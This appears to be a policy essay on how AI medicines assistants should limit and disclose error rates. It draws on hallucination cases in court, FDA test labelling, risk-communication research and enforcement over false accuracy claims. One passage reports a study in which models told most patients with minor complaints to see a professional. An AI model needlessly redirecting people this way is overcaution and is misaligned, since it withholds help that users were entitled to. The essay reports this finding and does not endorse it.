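Courts punish lawyers who submit citations that a model invented. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over six cases that ChatGPT had made up. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines weren't deterring such conduct and removed three lawyers from the case. In *Ayinde* (2025), London's High Court considered two such incidents together. In one, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist. The court warned that lawyers who cite non-existent authorities risk contempt proceedings.

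In effect, these courts set an error limit of zero for what lawyers file, however often the model is wrong. This is reasonable because anyone with a legal database, including the opposing side, can check in a minute or two whether a case exists. Sanctions will do less to stop lawyers from citing real cases that don't support their point. These errors are harder to notice, and Fan and colleagues' results suggest that web search also does less to prevent them than to prevent citations of nonexistent cases.

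People can also challenge a model's false statements about them under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have mistakes corrected. In 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data-protection authority after ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered his children. An earlier complaint to Austria's authority concerned a public figure's date of birth. In 2024 a taskforce of European data-protection authorities concluded that warning users about ChatGPT's unreliability was not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

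The principle protects individuals, so a low average error rate does not excuse a model's false claim that someone is a murderer. But it covers only personal data. If a model tells a patient the wrong maximum dose of paracetamol, the patient can't use the principle, because the dose is not information about the patient.

### Whether accuracy rules make things worse

Li, Yi and Chen argue that rules aimed at accuracy can increase the harms they are meant to prevent, which they call the "accuracy paradox". Their main reason is that people trust a model more and check fewer of its answers as it gets more of them right, so the remaining errors are more likely to do damage. Even if only 0.1% or 0.2% of answers in medicine or law are wrong, users will struggle to tell which ones.

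They also argue that accuracy is too narrow a target. A model can combine true statements into a misleading whole, flatter a user or present one side of a dispute without saying anything false. If regulators reward agreement with a fixed set of correct answers, developers may train models to give safe, conventional answers to questions on which people reasonably disagree. Li, Yi and Chen also consider the GDPR's right to correction a poor fit, because it assumes a stable record and a model may give a different answer each time.

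Making a model more accurate can lead users to act on wrong answers more often, if they trust it more and check it less. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are wrong and users notice half of those errors, so they act on wrong answers 2.5% of the time. If the error rate falls to 3% and users stop checking altogether, they act on wrong answers 3% of the time. If it falls to 1%, they are better off even without checking. The same is true whenever the new error rate is lower than the rate at which users acted on wrong answers before.

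The total number of errors could still rise if people used the more accurate model much more often or for more serious decisions. At an error rate of 1%, people who asked three times as many questions and checked nothing would act on more wrong answers than before. They would also get about three times as many right answers, so the comparison should include the benefits.

Some of the evidence that Li, Yi and Chen cite doesn't test the paradox directly. In one study, 54 participants wrote essays, and those who used a language model showed lower brain connectivity and engaged less with their own ideas. In another, AI assistance made the stories of 293 writers more fluent but more alike. Both studies compared people who had AI help with people who didn't, so neither shows that a more accurate model does more damage than a less accurate one.

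Li, Yi and Chen accept that better accuracy reduces some hallucinations and do not oppose improving it, but they want regulators also to require models to express uncertainty and draw on a wider range of sources and views. This is a strong case against relying on accuracy alone for political or historical questions. It is much weaker for a question about a child's dose of paracetamol, where only a narrow range of answers is safe.

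A well-designed accuracy rule can also answer part of the objection about trust. If a regulator limits the rate of errors that remain after human review, and tests the system with its real users, the result includes any loss of vigilance. A hospital that switched to a more accurate model would have to remeasure how many errors its pharmacists caught. If the pharmacists had become complacent enough to let more errors reach patients, the new system would do worse on the test, even with the better model.

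## What users should be told about errors, and in what form

An error limit protects users even if they never hear of it, but they need other information to decide which answers to check and whether to call a pharmacist instead. Makers of diagnostic tests already have to give buyers this kind of information.

### What a test's label tells its buyer

In June 2025, the FDA cleared a version of Abbott's BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 test, for use in clinics. Innolitics' *BinaxNOW COVID-19 Ag Card* (2025) reproduces the agency's summary. The test is for people with symptoms, who must either take it twice, at least 48 hours apart, or follow a single negative result with a laboratory test. A negative result is only "presumptive" and does not rule out infection. In two studies of 604 people, the test agreed with the laboratory test on 86.9% of positives (95% confidence interval 81.7–90.8%) and 98.5%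 of negatives (96.7–99.3%). These figures date from November 2020 to July 2022, and the summary includes a warning that the test may perform differently against newer variants.

A hospital that buys a medicines assistant needs the equivalent of each item, including the presumptive negative, which is easy to overlook. If an answer mentions no interaction between two drugs, the patient may conclude that there is none, but the assistant may have failed to mention one.

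FDA changed the instructions for home tests in 2022 after a large field study. More than 7,000 people without symptoms enrolled, and each used one of three authorised home tests every 48 hours for 15 days. They also sent swabs to a laboratory. Among the 5,609 people whom the researchers could analyse, 154 became infected. The table shows how many infections the home tests found when people started testing on the first day the laboratory detected the virus:

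| | No symptoms that day | Symptoms that day |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 9 of 97 (9%) | 34 of 57 (60%) |
| Two tests, 48 hours apart | 35 of 89 (39%) | 47 of 51 (92%) |
| Three tests, 48 hours apart | 44 of 78 (56%) | 44 of 47 (94%) |

FDA's *At-Home COVID-19 Antigen Tests* (2022) tells the public that the tests should generally detect at least 80% of infections. That figure would have badly misled a person without symptoms who relied on it on the first day.

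Repeating the test helped more than it would have if errors were independent, probably because the virus multiplies between tests. With independent errors, the expected result after two tests was 84% for people with symptoms and 18% for people without, but the actual results were 92% and 39%. Asking a language model the same question two days later doesn't have this advantage, because the model still has the same gaps.

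The old instructions told people without symptoms to test at least twice, 24 to 36 hours apart. In August 2022 FDA advised them to test three times at 48-hour intervals, and people with symptoms to test twice. FDA made this a condition of authorisation in November. *Revisions Related to Serial (Repeat) Testing for the EUAs of Antigen IVDs* (2022) gave developers 10 business days to submit new labels. Once FDA agreed to the wording, they had 20 business days to update apps and 30 to update paper leaflets. Kits already in shops kept their old leaflets. The developer of a medicines assistant can change its notice for every user at once, so it has less excuse for an outdated one.

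The new labels give figures to professionals and instructions to patients. The home leaflet includes the question "How accurate is this test?", but the answer contains no number. The answer explains that repeat testing improves accuracy and gives a web address for the professionals' instructions, which contain the table above. The patients' instructions cover when to test again, when to isolate and whom to call.

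This makes the leaflet easy to follow, but it leaves out a caveat that patients may need. The leaflet states that anyone who tests positive very likely has COVID-19. Only the professionals' version adds that a positive result may need confirmation where infection is unlikely. As the FDA warned laboratories in 2020, most positive results can be false when very few people are infected.

### Counts, percentages and words

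Doctors also struggle with accuracy figures given as probabilities. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer told 24 experienced doctors that 0.3% of people screened have colon cancer, that a stool test finds 50% of cancers, and that it gives a false positive for 3% of people without cancer. They asked how likely a patient with a positive result was to have cancer. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that the answers ranged from 1% to 99%, when the right answer is about 5%. Another 24 doctors got the same facts as counts, and 16 of them answered correctly.

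Of every 10,000 people, 30 have cancer, and 15 of those 30 test positive. About 300 of the other 9,970 also test positive, so 15 of the roughly 315 people with a positive result have cancer. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies. They all come from one group, so they already reflect how common the cancer is, and nobody has to apply a formula.

Later research confirms the advantage of natural frequencies, but most people still get the answer wrong when they use them. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites estimates that about 4% of people solve such problems with conditional probabilities and about 24% with natural frequencies. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which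 329 medical and psychology students got 36.2% of answers right with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds and likelihood ratios. A notice should therefore give users the final figure rather than leave them to work it out.

Suppose that the medicines assistant adds a warning to answers that are more likely to be wrong. Its developer could report that 0.2% of answers contain a severe error, that 60% of the answers with a severe error carry a warning, and that 4.9% of the other answers do. The same facts are clearer as counts. Of 10,000 answers, 500 carry a warning, and 12 of those contain a severe error. So do 8 of the 9,500 answers without a warning.

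A single rate such as "20 in 10,000 answers" is not a natural frequency in this sense, and there is little evidence that people understand it better than "0.2%". *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 99 articles on how to present one probability. Studies comparing percentages with counts had conflicting results on which is easier to identify or remember. *Evidence-Based Risk Communication*, an earlier review of 91 studies, was also inconclusive, though it found that bar charts and pictures of affected people improved understanding.

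The stronger reason for using counts is that they usually make clear what the developer counted. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids, criticises statements like "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because they don't specify the group. An "error rate of 0.2%" has the same fault, as it could refer to claims, answers or conversations. A percentage also works if it names the unit, as in "0.2% of answers".

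Using the same base for every rate also makes the rates easier to compare. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues) reports strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates such as 20 and 10 in 10,000 than from "1 in 500" and "1 in 1,000". One small study in Ancker and colleagues' review found better recall with bases of 100 or 1,000 than with 5,000 or 10,000, which favours "2 in 1,000". But the best pharmacist in the earlier example makes 5 severe errors in 10,000 answers, which would become an awkward 0.5 in 1,000.

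The format can also change how large a risk seems. *From numerical to empathy* reports an experiment in which people judged small probabilities to be higher when they saw them as a percentage or as "1 in X" than as "X in 100". Developers could choose whichever format made their product look best, so a regulator should prescribe one for all developers.

Words convey error rates less accurately than either kind of number. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten trials and found that people consistently overestimate the risk of side effects when leaflets describe it in words. CMA Joule (2023), summarising a systematic review, reports that people take "rare" to mean 10% on average, about 100 times the rate it is meant to indicate on medicine labels. Users told that "serious mistakes are rare" would therefore expect about 1,000 serious mistakes in 10,000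 answers, when the true number is 20.

### Why users should know the error rate

Patients can compare the assistant with their alternatives only if they know how often each is wrong. In the earlier example, the assistant makes 20 severe errors in 10,000 answers and an average pharmacist makes 10, so the pharmacist's answer is worth 0.2 units more. Calling the pharmacist is worthwhile if the time and trouble involved amount to less than 0.2 units. A parent who would have to wait an hour on the phone might reasonably prefer the assistant. The developer can't make this choice for patients, because it doesn't know how much time and trouble the call would take each of them.

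Medical law already protects choices of this kind. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about any material risk of a treatment. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, and the court stressed that percentages alone can't determine this. The ruling covers doctors, not software, but the patient bears the risk in both cases. By the court's test, a patient should be told about a 0.2% chance of a wrong dose, but not about the same chance of a wrong approval date.

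Disclosure also makes the relationship between developer and user fairer. The developer knows the error rate and earns money from the service, while the patient bears most of the risk and can't discover the rate alone. Even if 200 in 10,000 answers contained a severe error, a patient who asked one question a week would have about a 35% chance of going a year without receiving one, and many patients who did get a wrong answer would never notice.

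Keeping error rates secret also hurts careful developers. If buyers can't tell a system with 20 severe errors in 10,000 answers from one with 200, a developer who spends more on accuracy can't charge more for it. The economist George Akerlof made a similar argument about used cars in 1970.

Knowing the rate of severe errors helps patients decide whether to check an answer. Suppose the effort of reading the package leaflet counts as 0.1 units, and reading it catches 90% of severe errors. By the earlier formula, checking is worthwhile if more than about 5.6 answers in 10,000 contain a severe error, so it is clearly worthwhile at 20 in 10,000 and not worthwhile at 2 in 10,000. A warning that the assistant "can make mistakes" is true at both rates, so it doesn't help the patient decide.

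### What providers tell users now

That kind of general warning is still the most common. ChatGPT, for example, has long displayed a warning under its chat box that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Users see the same warning whether they ask about a recipe or an insulin dose.

Developers publish error rates mainly in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Few patients read these reports, and the figures rarely fit a particular use. It is also unclear whether some figures, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5 with browsing, are rates per claim or per answer.

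The answers themselves may also contain a disclaimer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to 17 models, three times each. They counted answers in which the model stated that it was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice:

| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
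|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Disclaimers were rarest in answers about medicines and drug interactions, the kind a medicines assistant gives, appearing in 2.5% of them across all years. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of its answers about medicines.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit their own results, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of only four models from that year, included a disclaimer in 26–69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. More accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers with images, but this may only mean that newer models were both more accurate and less likely to include one.

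The study did not count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) did, and its results look like the opposite. Four models answered 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms, and 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a professional. The advice became more urgent as the symptoms became more serious, but three of the models also told most patients with minor complaints to see a professional when online advice would have been enough at first. By 2025, models rarely mentioned their own limits but almost always referred people with symptoms to a professional.

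Other 2026 studies found that the frequency of disclaimers depends heavily on the task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports them in 82.8% of answers to written questions about low back pain but only 28% of answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in at most 11.7% of its answers about mammograms. Developers have since released successors to all these models, so none of the figures describes what users see today.

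### Objections to disclosure

People may ignore warnings, though Reis and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. They cite one study suggesting that disclaimers alone have little effect on what users think or do, and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

The way a model expresses uncertainty seems to matter. In a 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could be due to chance.

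Selective warnings are also more informative than constant ones. If 9,700 of 10,000 answers carry a warning and 20 answers contain a severe error, at most one warning in 485 accompanies a severe error. In the example with 500 warnings, the figure is about one in 42, which gives patients a much better reason to check. Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer with every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. Adapting it is useful, but patients will probably learn to skip a disclaimer that always appears.

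Selective warnings work only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten descriptions of eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer was almost uncorrelated with the share that were potentially harmful. Patients may also trust an answer more because it has no warning. In the example, 8 of the 20 severe errors have no warning, and users should be told that this happens.

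A single figure can mislead people whose use differs from the average, as the 80% figure for home COVID-19 tests did. The developer can publish separate figures, but this helps only if users can tell which one applies to them. Patients know whether they are asking about a child or take several medicines, but not whether their question is hard for the assistant. When it is, the assistant itself has to add a warning or decline to answer.

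A third objection is that disclosure shifts blame to users. A developer could argue that a patient who took the wrong dose had been told to check it. Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, but the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* did not expect customers to double-check the chatbot. A notice should never replace the error limit or reduce the developer's liability. A specific figure also exposes the developer to more scrutiny than a vague warning, because someone can test whether it is true.

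Publishing an error rate might also frighten people into using something worse. In the earlier example, web searches lead to severe errors in 30 of 10,000 cases. If patients ask a search engine 1,000 questions instead of asking the assistant, they will get about one more severe error, while asking a pharmacist would result in about one fewer. The notice should therefore direct worried patients to a pharmacist rather than just tell them to be careful.

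### Hospitals, pharmacists and patients

What the developer owes each user depends on the decision that the user has to make and on what they can check for themselves.

| | What they decide | What they should get |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital that buys the system | Whether it meets the hospital's own limit | The full test report, with definitions, confidence intervals, results by patient group and type of error, the version tested and notice of any change |
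| A pharmacist who approves drafts | Which drafts to check and how closely | Examples of typical errors, the subjects where they occur and how many errors reviewers miss |
| A patient | Whether to use the assistant and act on an answer | One figure, what kind of mistakes to expect, what to check and whom to ask |

The hospital can run its own tests and negotiate a contract, so it mainly needs data. Providing some of that data will become a legal duty in the EU when the AI Act's requirement to state accuracy in the instructions takes effect. The hospital then has to pass on what its staff and patients need, so that the information reaches the pharmacist who approves the drafts and not just the purchasing department.

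Professionals need to see counts as much as patients do. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a systematic review, found that they understand sensitivity and specificity poorly. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites a study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists got a question about breast cancer screening wrong. Giving pharmacists a low error rate without further detail could be harmful, because someone who knows only that 20 drafts in 10,000 contain a severe error may reasonably stop reading closely. Telling pharmacists that most of those errors are missing warnings about other medicines is more useful, since they can then check for those warnings.

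Patients are the least able to check answers, so they depend most on the limit on the error rate. The developer can still make checking easier. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* proposes permanent, prominent disclaimers, prompts to consult a doctor and links to reputable sources. A link to the right page of the package leaflet would probably help most. If the link reduced the effort of checking from 0.1 to 0.02 units, checking would be worthwhile at any severe error rate above about 1 in 10,000.

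### False accuracy claims

A published error rate is useful only if it is accurate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain what any such figure means and how the company calculated it, and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

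Hospitals need an explanation of what the error rate measures and of how it was tested. A "severe hallucination rate" may leave out omissions, and a rate per sentence would be much lower than one per summary. The explanation of the method would also show whether the test was large enough to support such a low rate.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted on a similar claim in 2025. Workado had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text, little better than tossing a coin, and that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing. The final order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The company must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

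Neither case obliges other companies to publish an error rate. A company that publishes a figure risks an investigation if the figure is wrong, while one that says only that its model "can make mistakes" risks very little. Enforcing honesty without requiring disclosure could therefore lead companies to replace figures with vague warnings. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every provider of a high-risk service to publish its error rate, measured by a standard definition and method.

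### A notice for the medicines assistant

Suppose that the developer's test of 12,750 answers found 17 severe errors, the most that its rules allowed. That is about 13 in 10,000, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 20. The hospital should get both figures. Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that people answer questions about a risk more easily from one number than from a range, so patients should get one. The upper bound is the safer choice, because it is less likely to understate the risk. Suppose also that 13 of the 17 errors were missing warnings and the other four were wrong doses. The notice could then read:

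> This assistant answers questions about medicines. No pharmacist checks its answers before you see them. About 20 in every 10,000 answers contain a mistake that could harm you if you followed it. Most of these mistakes are missing warnings, usually about another medicine or a health problem. The rest are wrong doses. A medicine may be unsafe for you even if the answer gives no warning. Before you take, change or stop a medicine, compare the answer with the leaflet in the packet. Ask a pharmacist if the two differ, if you take other medicines, if you are pregnant or if the medicine is for a child. If you may have taken too much, do not use this assistant. Call emergency services or a poisons helpline now. We measured these figures in November 2026, using 12,750 answers to patients' questions. Whenever we change the assistant, we test it again and update this notice.
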